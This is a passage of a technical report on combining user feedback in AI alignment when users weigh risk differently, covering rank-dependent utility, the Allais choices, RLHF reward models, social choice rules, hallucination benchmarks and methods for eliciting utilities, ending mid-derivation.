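# Combining user feedback on AI systems with random outputs when users weigh risk differently

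## Random AI outputs, attitudes to risk and rules for combining rankings

Developers of AI systems use people's judgements to decide how those systems should behave. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores outputs to predict these choices, and train the AI system to produce high-scoring outputs. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) criticise this procedure for assuming that everybody's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. When people really do disagree, a single reward model still merges their preferences, but in a way that Conitzer and colleagues call "intransparent or flawed". They want developers to choose openly how to merge preferences,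 with help from social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences.

Users may disagree about an AI system because they prefer different answers, as when one wants short answers and another wants long ones, or because they have different attitudes to risk. A system that answers with some randomness may give a complete answer today and a misleading one tomorrow, and a change that makes complete answers more likely may also make misleading ones more likely. Two users who agree exactly on how good each kind of answer is can still disagree about whether the change is worth making, because they weigh the chances differently.

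### Configurations as lotteries

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, draws one piece according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is finished. The same request can therefore lead to different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, but Conitzer and colleagues mention reasons to keep some. It helps with creative work, and on a controversial question, a system that always gave the same answer would always leave out the same considerations.

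The surroundings also add randomness. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study a robot steering among pedestrians. The robot has seven possible movements, and the pedestrians' reactions to each are uncertain, so Tung and colleagues simulate each movement 50 times in each scene and treat the 50 results as its possible outcomes.

A configuration is one version or setting of an AI system. For a user, it amounts to a lottery, decision theory's term for a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an assistant has three configurations, A, B and C, and a request can end in four ways. Utility measures how good an outcome is for a user, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and all users of this assistant share the same utilities.

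| Outcome | Utility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | 0 | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| No answer | 1/3 | 43% | 26% | 51% |
| Partly useful answer | 2/3 | 43% | 51% | 26% |
| Complete answer | 1 | 7% | 8% | 15% |

The steps between outcomes are equal, so getting no answer instead of a misleading one is as large an improvement as getting a complete answer instead of a partly useful one. B is the most likely to give a misleading answer, but it often gives something useful. C is the most likely to give a complete answer, but it gives no answer more than half the time. A's chances of most outcomes are between those of B and C.

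The example assumes that users know these percentages exactly. In practice, developers can only estimate them, and people care about how vague the chances are as well as the chances themselves. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recall Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one whose proportions they don't know.

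### Expected utility and the Allais choices

The standard theory of choice under risk evaluates each lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A's expected utility is 0.07 × 0 + 0.43 × 1/3 + 0.43 × 2/3 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.500, B's is 0.507 and C's is 0.493. If all the users maximised expected utility, they would all rank B first, A second and C last, so the developer would have no disagreement to settle.

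Another way of doing this sum becomes important below. The outcomes form a staircase with a misleading answer at the bottom and three steps of 1/3 each. Under A, the chance of climbing at least one step is 93%, at least two is 50%, and all three is 7%. Multiplying each step by the chance of reaching it gives 1/3 × 0.93 + 1/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.07, which is again 0.500.

Expected utility is a flawed description of how people choose because it gives every percentage point of probability the same weight, wherever it falls on the scale. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this in 1953 with a pair of choices that textbooks usually present in dollars. In the first, a person chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and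 a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second.

No utilities can justify both decisions. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $5 million is 1 and that of $1 million is some number m in between, then choosing the certain $1 million requires m > 0.10 + 0.89m, or 0.11m > 0.10. Choosing the chance of $5 million in the second decision requires the opposite, 0.10 > 0.11m. Tversky and Kahneman interpret the example as showing that the difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 1.00 affects people more than the difference between 0.10 and 0.11.

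Tversky and Kahneman also tested the pattern on 156 money managers, with bets on the change in the Dow Jones index from one day to the next. In the first problem, 68% preferred $25,000 whatever the index did to a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points. This should make no difference to somebody who maximises expected utility, since both options lose the same amount in the same circumstances. But 77% chose the bet on $75,000, and 53% of the managers chose the $25,000 option in the first problem and the $75,000 bet in the second, which expected utility rules out. Among 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game, 46% made the equivalent pair of choices. The participants were not told any probabilities, but these choices contradict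 expected utility whatever probabilities they had in mind.

Shrinking two chances in proportion can have a similar effect. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, imagines a person who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but also prefers one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. The first preference implies that $100,000 has more than half the utility of $300,000, and the second implies that it has less than half. Yet the person hardly seems foolish, because certainty is very different from a coin toss, while one chance in a million feels much like two.

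### Rank-dependent utility

If people respond unevenly to probabilities, the natural fix is to transform the probabilities before multiplying. Psychologists were trying this by the 1940s, and in 1979 Kahneman and Tversky built it into prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. They replaced each outcome's probability p with a decision weight w(p).

This version can assign a better option a lower value than a worse one. Suppose that w(p) = p², and compare a configuration that always gives a partly useful answer with one that gives a partly useful answer half the time and a complete answer the other half. The second is clearly better, but its value is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.417, against 2/3 for the first. Squaring turns two probabilities of one half into two weights of one quarter, so the weights sum to only one half. Such a valuation violates stochastic dominance,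 the principle that moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one must raise the value of a lottery. Prospect theory dealt with this by assuming that people discard plainly inferior options before valuing the rest, which avoids the problem without correcting the valuation rule.

*Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) shows with diagrams that the flaw appears somewhere for any increasing w except w(p) = p. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If the decision weights in a lottery must add up to one, and each depends only on the probability of its own outcome, then the weights must equal the probabilities.

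Quiggin (1982) solved this problem in *A theory of anticipated utility* by applying the transformation to cumulative chances, which for the staircase means the chance of reaching each step or a higher one. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, settled questions about some of the paper's mathematics with a small change to the axioms. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the cumulative method in 1992. Most economists now call Quiggin's theory rank-dependent utility.

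Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Gₖ be the chance of outcome k or anything better. The value of the lottery, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives for a close relative of Quiggin's theory, is

V = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × w(G₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × w(G₃) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × w(Gₙ).

Here w is the probability weighting function, which is increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to the staircase sum for expected utility. If w(p) = p², the configuration that gives partly useful and complete answers equally often now has a value of 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is correctly higher than the 2/3 for one that always gives a partly useful answer.

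The formula also implies a weight for each outcome, which is w of the chance of that outcome or better minus w of the chance of something strictly better. These weights add up to one and depend on how each outcome ranks among the others. Diecidue and Wakker describe a pessimist facing equal chances of 30, 20 and 10, who might give half of the total weight to the 10, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 changes to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome and the pessimist gives it less weight, although its probability is still one third. Such weights may come from a mistaken belief that bad luck strikes more often than it does, or from a considered decision that bad outcomes deserve more attention. The formula is the same in both cases, which makes it hard to decide whether the weights should count.

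The shape of w represents the attitude to risk. It is convex (flat near 0 and steep near 1) for a pessimist and concave for an optimist. Many experiments suggest an inverse S, steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, which gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. Prelec summarises the estimates as curves that lie above the diagonal until about 1/3 and below it after that.

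Readers who compare published weighting curves should check whether each curve applies to the chance of "this or better" or the chance of "this or worse". Wakker points out that the choice makes no difference to the theory, provided that one replaces w(p) with 1 − w(1 − p) when changing direction. This replacement turns the convex curve p² into the concave curve 2p − p², so the same graph can describe a pessimist under one convention and an optimist under the other.

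Rank-dependent utility is consistent with the Allais choices. Choosing the certain million requires m > m × w(0.99) + (1 − m) × w(0.10), and choosing the chance of five million requires w(0.10) > m × w(0.11). Together these give 1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10), which expresses Tversky and Kahneman's remark about the last percentage point. With w(p) = p², the left side is 0.0199 and the right side is 0.0021, and a person makes both Allais choices whenever m lies between about 0.33 and 0.83. A concave w cannot satisfy the inequality, because it is flattest near certainty.

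### Three types of user

Suppose the assistant has three types of user, who share the utilities in the table above and differ only in w. Cautious users have w(p) = p², and hopeful users have w(p) = 2p − p². Inverse-S users have w(p) = 2p − 3p² + 2p³, which overweights small chances of the best and worst outcomes.

The three cumulative chances for A are 0.93, 0.50 and 0.07. The weighting for a cautious user squares these, giving 0.8649, 0.2500 and 0.0049, which add up to 1.1198. Each step is worth 1/3, so the value of A is 1.1198 / 3 = 0.373. The misleading answer, which has a 7% chance, gets a weight of 13.5%, while the complete answer, which is equally likely, gets 0.5%. These two weights are swapped for a hopeful user. An inverse-S user gives each of the two outcomes a weight of 12.6%.

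The other values follow in the same way.

| Users | w(p) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | p² | 0.373 | 0.359 | 0.346 | A, B, C |
| Hopeful | 2p − p² | 0.627 | 0.654 | 0.641 | B, C, A |
| Inverse-S | 2p − 3p² + 2p³ | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.517 | C, A, B |
| Expected utility | p | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.493 | B, A, C |

The cumulative chances show why. Moving from A to B lowers the chance of avoiding a misleading answer from 93% to 85%, raises the chance of an answer that is at least partly useful from 50% to 59%, and adds one point to the chance of a complete answer. For an expected-utility maximiser, the ten points gained in total outweigh the eight lost. A cautious user's w is steepest near certainty, so for them the eight points lost there outweigh the ten gained. Hopeful users give the loss very little weight. For inverse-S users, the decisive comparison is between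 A and C. C raises the chance of a complete answer from 7% to 15%, and these users are especially sensitive to changes in small chances of the best outcome.

The gaps in the table are small because the three configurations have almost the same expected utility. If one had been much better on average, all the types might well have agreed on it. The last ranking also depends on the exact curve. Prelec proposes w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1, which crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, whereas the curve in the example crosses at one half. With α = 0.65, which Prelec uses for illustration, the same calculation gives 0.480 for A, 0.478 for C and 0.471 for B, so A narrowly overtakes C. The inverse-S curve in the example is one of a family, and modelling real people would require estimating which curve fits them.

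All three types also leave out reference points. In Tversky and Kahneman's full theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind losses more than gains. A user whose reference point is getting no answer would see a misleading answer as a loss. Standard rank-dependent utility has no reference point, so it cannot explain some of the choices that Tversky and Kahneman report.

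### Curved utility and curved weighting

A dislike of risk can also come from the utilities, and in expected utility theory this is its only source. A person turns down a gamble because the step up from the middle outcome is worth less to them than the step down. Wakker remarks that most people are briefly disappointed when they first hear this explanation, since a utility function seems to describe how much someone appreciates money, not how they feel about risk. Rank-dependent utility allows a dislike of risk to come from the utilities or from the way a person weights probabilities, and a user's behaviour may reflect either or both.

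We often cannot distinguish them from a single choice. For example, one user of the assistant maximises expected utility but finds a misleading answer so bad that getting no answer has a utility of 0.65 on their scale. Another user has the utilities in the table and the cautious w. Both choose between a configuration that never answers and one that gives a complete answer 30% of the time, no answer 50% of the time and a misleading answer 20% of the time. The first user compares 0.65 with 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.625, and the second compares 0.333 with 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.64 = 0.273. Both prefer the configuration that never answers.

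Allais's method distinguishes the two users by replacing a 50% chance of no answer with a 50% chance of a misleading answer in both configurations. The choice is now between a 50% chance of no answer and a 30% chance of a complete answer, with a misleading answer otherwise. The expected-utility maximiser still prefers the chance of no answer, which has an expected utility of 0.325 against 0.300. The cautious user switches to the chance of a complete answer, because 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083 is less than 0.30² = 0.09. The cautious user originally chose no answer because it was certain, and neither option now has a certain outcome.

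Confusing the two sources causes practical problems for a developer who learns from feedback. A learning method built on expected utility can account for caution only by adjusting the utilities, so it may overestimate how much users dislike an outcome when they are really overweighting its probability. Tung and colleagues tested this on their navigation task with simulated users. When the simulated users weighted probabilities and felt losses as prospect theory describes, a learner that allowed for this chose better actions, by the users' own values, than a learner that assumed expected utility, and more data did not close the gap. When the simulated users maximised expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the extra parameters only made learning less efficient. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not establish how large the error would be with real users.

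### Rules for combining rankings

A social choice rule turns many people's rankings or valuations into one collective ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century, with a revival in the twentieth under Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. The classic input is a set of rankings such as "A, then B, then C", but a rule may also use approvals, grades or numerical values. The output may be a complete collective ranking, a single winner or a probability distribution over the options. Conitzer and colleagues note that the output can differ in kind from the input, as when people compare plain answers and the rule returns a distribution over answers. They also show that the choice of rule can decide the result, with an example in which three well-known rules turn the same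 23 voters' rankings of three alternatives into three different collective rankings, each with a different alternative on top. Numerical input raises the further question of whether one person's values can be compared with another's. If a hopeful user values B at 0.654 and a cautious user values it at 0.359, this does not by itself show that B does more for the hopeful user, since both would get the same answers with the same chances.

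Earlier writers mostly examined the properties of particular rules. Arrow instead began with properties that one might demand of any rule and asked which rules have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts. One of the least controversial is the unanimity, or Pareto, condition, which says that if every user prefers one lottery to another, the collective ranking must place it higher too. Suppose the developer adds a fourth configuration, D, which works like A except that it gives a misleading answer only 5% of the time and no answer 45% of the time. The chance of avoiding a misleading answer rises from 93% to 95%, and the other two cumulative chances do not change. Since w is increasing for every user, every user values D above A, so any rule that meets the condition must rank D above A. The condition does not help to rank A, B and C because users disagree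 about each pair. Cautious and inverse-S users prefer A to B, but hopeful users do not. Inverse-S users object to placing B above C, and cautious users object to placing C above A.

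## Choosing what users compare

Cautious, hopeful and inverse-S users disagree about A, B and C. A developer can settle this disagreement only if it shows up in the feedback, and whether it does depends on what users compare.

### Comparing finished answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on comparisons of finished answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which one model named Jacob Zuma as the president of South Africa, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

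Let r(y) be the reward, or score, that the reward model gives to answer y. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

When two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%. The developer chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count. The developer then trains the system to maximise its average reward, the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers, where π(y) is the probability that the system gives answer y and r(y) is that answer's reward. A penalty keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour.

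Suppose the assistant's developer draws one answer from each of two configurations, A and B, and asks a user which is better. All users rank the four outcomes in the same order, so they all give any pair the same label. B's answer beats A's when B gives no answer and A misleads (0.26 × 0.07), when B's answer is partly useful and A's is worse (0.51 × 0.50), or when B's answer is complete and A's is not (0.08 × 0.93). These probabilities add up to 34.8%.

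| Comparison | First is better | Second is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 34.8% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| A against C | 34.8% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| B against C | 39.0% | 32.1% | 28.9% |

The labels favour B over A, although cautious and inverse-S users prefer A as a lottery. A proof derived for this report, not taken from the literature, shows that more labels would not help. A finished answer is a lottery with one certain outcome, so in the rank-dependent formula the chance of reaching each step is 1 up to that outcome and 0 above it. Every user has w(1) = 1 and w(0) = 0, so the answer's value is the utility of its outcome. Two users with the same utilities and the same tendency to make mistakes therefore produce the same labels with the same probabilities whatever their w, so no method can recover w from the labels.

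Win rates also leave out how much better the winning answer is. If one configuration gives a complete answer 60% of the time and a misleading one otherwise, and another always gives a partly useful answer, the first wins 60% of comparisons but has lower expected utility (0.60 against 0.67). The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the differences from how consistently people choose, assuming that they make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality.

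Even if the fitted rewards match the utilities perfectly, the average in the training objective is only the expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. Raising B's chance of avoiding a misleading answer from 85% to 86% adds 0.0033 to the average, as does raising its chance of a complete answer from 8% to 9%. For a cautious user, the first change adds 0.0057 and the second only 0.0006. The penalty term is not linear, but it measures distance from the earlier model, not users' attitudes to risk.

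Theoretical work often makes the same assumption. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) define a user's welfare as an average over the requests a model will receive and the probabilities of its choices. Nash learning, an alternative that does not use a reward, still averages comparisons of single answers.

A developer could replace the average with a more cautious objective, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst results. Over the worst 10%, A scores 0.10, C scores 0.07 and B scores 0. This ranks C above B, but the cautious users in the example prefer B. Tung and colleagues note that such objectives make the machine cautious without modelling the caution of the people it learns from.

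Ignoring w does no harm when training can make better answers more likely. According to Halpern and colleagues, training ideally multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(β × r(y)), where β sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Since the multiplier is larger for better answers, the chance of reaching every step of the staircase rises, and all users benefit. Starting from A, with β = 1 and rewards equal to utilities, training would reduce misleading answers from 7% to about 4% and raise complete ones from 7% to about 11%. Attitudes to risk matter when the system cannot tell in advance which of its answers will turn out well.

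### Guessing and abstaining

A model that is unsure of a fact can guess or say that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct guess is as good as a complete answer, a wrong one is as bad as a misleading answer, and abstaining has the utility of no answer, 1/3. Someone who maximises expected utility wants the model to guess when its chance p of being right is above 33%. A cautious user wants it to guess only above 58%, where p² exceeds 1/3. The threshold is 18% for a hopeful user and 24% for an inverse-S user, but training on average reward applies one threshold to everybody.

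Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted ones.

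Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate in October 2026 at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate also varies with reasoning effort. Carbon's 11% is at high effort, and the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists 4% for it at medium effort.

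The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. The percentage of all answers that are wrong is the published percentage correct minus the published net score, since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. For Opus 5.5, the net score and the hallucination rate imply the percentages below.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted |
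|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are a real case of the disagreement in the running example. If everything in the last column has a utility of 1/3, both have an expected utility of about 0.71. Cautious users prefer Carbon, by 0.53 to 0.51, and so do inverse-S users, by 0.67 to 0.63. Hopeful users prefer Opus 5.5, by 0.91 to 0.88. All three types prefer Fable 5.2 to either, because it gets many more answers right. The figures come from hard questions without search tools, so the percentages would be different in everyday use.

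A test's scoring rule also determines how much risk is worth taking. The net score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an incorrect answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model that always abstained would have come fourth on this score among the 36 they tested in 2025. A test that counts only correct answers rewards every guess. A developer who trains a model to do well on either kind of test adopts its risk threshold without asking users.

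### Comparing whole configurations

To learn about w, the developer has to let users compare lotteries. One way is to show them the percentages for A, B and C and ask for a ranking. This format is the closest to the theory, since w applies to stated chances, and it can include risks that users might never meet themselves. But a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose count as the same outcome in a table of percentages. Putting an event into words can also make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, mention an experiment in which people who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested then judged this more likely.

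People also choose differently when they learn the chances from experience rather than from a description, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read these numbers accept the certain loss. In the experience version, people see a button for each option, and each click shows a random result from that option. They click as often as they like and then make one real choice. Most of them take the gamble, as if they gave the 10% chance too little weight.

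Across many such studies, the gap averages 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and 7 when both are risky. In studies where every click has real consequences, the figures are 22.7 and 7.9. The smaller figures apply better to the assistant because A, B and C are all risky, although they come from gambles for money.

Much of the gap comes from small samples. Five answers from B include no misleading answer 44% of the time, so many users who try B briefly will think it is safer than it is. Those who see one will overestimate the risk, because even one in five is 20%, which is above B's actual rate. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, show that pooling these users creates a further error. Suppose a complete answer has a 10% chance, and half of the users see none in five tries while the other half see one. For inverse-S users, the average of w(0) and w(0.2)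 is 0.148, but w(0.1) is 0.172, so the pooled data would make these users look less sensitive to small chances than they are.

Missing rare events cannot fully explain the gap, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found one even when the risky option had two equally likely results. A gap in choices also doesn't prove that experience changes w. Aydogan and Gao describe mixed results from studies that measured weighting directly, with experience weakening the extra weight on small chances in some and making the inverse S more pronounced in others.

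A batch of sampled answers lets users see real answers without waiting for months of use, but small batches have the sampling problem just described. If a user sees five answers from A and five from B, B's batch contains more misleading answers than A's only 43% of the time, even though B misleads twice as often. The developer can avoid this by building batches of 100 answers in exactly the right proportions, with 15 misleading answers for B and 7 for A. Aydogan and Gao did something similar in their experiment, where participants drew all the items in a finite set, so what they saw matched the true probabilities.

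The developer must also explain what the batch stands for. If the user will receive one answer drawn at random from it, the batch is a lottery and w applies. If the user is judging which 100 answers are better as a collection, there is no uncertainty, and someone who adds up the utilities will choose by the average. The display can also influence people. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, Kopsacheilis (2017) gave some participants a table of their past draws and found that the number of rows it could hold strongly affected how long they kept sampling.

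Users could instead rank the configurations after using each for a long time. Their rankings would reflect things that percentages leave out, such as how much damage a misleading answer did to their work. But each user makes different requests and so faces a different lottery, and users tend to give recent results too much weight. Small differences are also almost impossible to notice. A gives misleading answers 7% of the time and C 8%, so a user would need about 5,500 uses of each before the expected difference in the number of misleading answers was twice its standard deviation.

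By then, the developer may have changed the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate on the earlier version of the AA-Omniscience test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A user who had learned from experience how far to trust one model would have had to learn again after each change.

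### One use or a thousand uses

Whichever format the developer chooses, the question has to specify the number of uses. A single use of B has a 15% chance of producing a misleading answer. If results are independent, 1,000 uses produce about 150 misleading answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11. The user will almost certainly get between 115 and 185, so little uncertainty remains for w to weight.

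The effect on the rankings is again derived here, not taken from a source. Suppose users care about their average utility over 1,000 independent uses. With w(p) = p², the value of a lottery equals the expected value of the lower of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. An average over 1,000 uses is close to normally distributed, so the lower of two draws is on average about 0.564 standard deviations below the mean. Hopeful users value the lottery at the expected higher draw, which is the same distance above the mean. For inverse-S users, w(1 − p) = 1 − w(p), so their extra weights on the two extremes cancel out and they value the lottery at its mean.

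The standard deviation of utility in one use is 0.243 for A and 0.281 for both B and C. Dividing by √1,000 gives the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 uses, which is 0.0077 for A and 0.0089 for B and C.

| Users | A | B | C | Ranking over 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.496 | 0.502 | 0.488 | B, A, C |
| Hopeful | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.498 | B, A, C |
| Inverse-S | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.493 | B, A, C |

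Users no longer disagree, and they all rank the options as an expected-utility maximiser would. Cautious users switch from A to B at about 11 uses, far fewer than 1,000.

This depends heavily on the results being independent. A model that gets tax law wrong may mislead the same user every time the subject comes up. In the extreme case where one draw decides all 1,000 results, users value and rank the options as they would for a single use. Adding up utilities also assumes that good answers can make up for bad ones, which is doubtful if one misleading answer leads someone to take the wrong dose of a drug.

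People may not apply the same w to a long series as to a single decision. Aydogan and Gao point out that economists designed most models of choice under risk, including rank-dependent utility, for single decisions, and that nearly all the evidence on weighting comes from such decisions. They also cite an experiment in which people who chose repeatedly and saw the results moved towards risk neutrality, the same direction as in the table above.

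A user may think about the risk in a single request, while a developer may think about the total across all requests. A user with one urgent question faces a 15% chance of a misleading answer from B, while a developer who serves a million requests with B can expect about 150,000 misleading answers. Whose view of the risk should take priority is a separate, ethical question. The rankings in the running example concern a single request, so a developer who wants to collect them should ask users which configuration they would choose for their next request only.

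## Measuring each user's utilities and probability weighting

A developer can learn from a user's ranking of A, B and C which configuration the user wants for the next request, but very little about how the user would rank configurations that don't exist yet. To predict that ranking, the developer needs to know the user's utilities and w. Either can make a user dislike risk, so the developer has to find out how much each contributes.

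### How the wrong model distorts utilities

A simple way to measure the utility of an outcome is to have the user compare getting it for certain with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The developer varies the chance of the best outcome until the user finds the two options equally good. Decision analysts call this chance the probability equivalent. It equals the utility of the sure outcome if the user maximises expected utility. Otherwise, the utility is the user's weighting function w applied to the probability equivalent, and the developer doesn't know w.

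Suppose, for this example only, that an inverse-S user assigns a utility of 0 to no answer, 0.40 to a partly useful answer and 1 to a complete answer. This user would be about indifferent between a sure partly useful answer and a gamble with a 32% chance of a complete answer and a 68% chance of no answer, because w(0.32) is about 0.40. A learning method that assumes expected utility would therefore put the utility of a partly useful answer at 0.32.

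Now the developer offers only a 50% chance of a partly useful answer. This chance is worth w(0.50) × 0.40 = 0.20 to the user, who would trade it for a 12% chance of a complete answer, since w(0.12) is also about 0.20. Under expected utility, this trade implies that the partly useful answer has a utility of 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24. The earlier estimate was 0.32, but the answer is just as useful as before, so expected utility is the wrong model for this user.

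Averaging the two estimates gives 0.28, which is further from the true value than 0.32. A system that relied on this average would choose a 30% chance of a complete answer over a guaranteed, partly useful one, although the user values the chance at 0.38 and the guaranteed answer at 0.40.

The same two questions give different results for other users with the same utilities.

| Users | Trade for a sure partly useful answer | Inferred utility | Trade for a 50% chance of one | Inferred utility |
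|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 40% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Cautious | 63% | 0.63 | 32% | 0.63 |
| Hopeful | 23% | 0.23 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Inverse-S | 32% | 0.32 | 12% | 0.24 |

Cautious users pass the test, although the inferred utility is far too high. They pass because their w is a power of p (this explanation is derived here, not taken from a source). If w(p) = pᶜ and the utility is u, the first trade satisfies p₁ᶜ = u. The second, starting from a chance q, satisfies p₂ᶜ = qᶜ × u, so p₂ = q × p₁, and dividing by q always gives p₁ again. A mismatch proves that expected utility fails, but it can also fail without one, so the developer also needs questions like Allais's first pair, which cautious users do answer inconsistently with expected utility.

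These errors are large enough to change every ranking in the running example. Suppose the developer measures probability equivalents for no answer and a partly useful answer, with a misleading answer as the worst outcome and a complete answer as the best. The developer then treats these equivalents as utilities and calculates the expected utility of A, B and C. The calculation below is also original to this report.

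| Users | Inferred utility of no answer (true value 0.33) | Inferred utility of a partly useful answer (true value 0.67) | Predicted ranking | True ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.58 | 0.82 | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Hopeful | 0.18 | 0.42 | C, B, A | B, C, A |
| Inverse-S | 0.24 | 0.76 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

For inverse-S users, the prediction is the exact opposite of what they want. Because they overweight small chances of the best outcome, they accept a 24% chance of a complete answer instead of certainly getting none. The developer infers that these users consider getting no answer nearly as bad as being misled, and so rates C lower because it often gives no answer.

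### Certainty equivalents

A developer can also hold the lottery fixed and ask the user which sure outcome is equally good, called the certainty equivalent. This requires an outcome that can vary smoothly, such as the time an answer saves, rather than the assistant's four kinds of answer. If a user finds a 50% chance of saving 60 minutes as good as saving 15 minutes for certain, the certainty equivalent is 15 minutes.

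One such answer does not separate utility from weighting, and neither do more answers if every lottery offers a single prize or nothing. Suppose one user values every minute equally and has w(p) = p². Another maximises expected utility, but their utility is the square root of the minutes saved. The first user values a chance p of saving 60 minutes at 60p² minutes. For the second, that chance has an expected utility of p × √60, which is also the utility of saving 60p² minutes for certain, so the two users give the same answer for every p.

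The two users value a lottery differently once its worse outcome is above zero. For equal chances of 60 and 20 minutes, the first user's certainty equivalent is 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 minutes. The second user's is the square of the average of √60 and √20, or about 37 minutes. *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) calls lotteries of this kind essential for separating utility from probability weighting, but warns that noise in people's answers can still make the two hard to tell apart.

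### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a way to measure utilities without knowing w. The method compares two lotteries with the same probabilities, so that the weights cancel out.

Suppose one version of the assistant has a 50% chance of saving 60 minutes and otherwise saves nothing. Another has a 50% chance of saving 50 minutes and otherwise saves x minutes. The user adjusts x until the two are equally good, and settles on 8. In the rank-dependent formula, this means that

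w(0.5) × [u(60) − u(50)] = (1 − w(0.5)) × [u(8) − u(0)].

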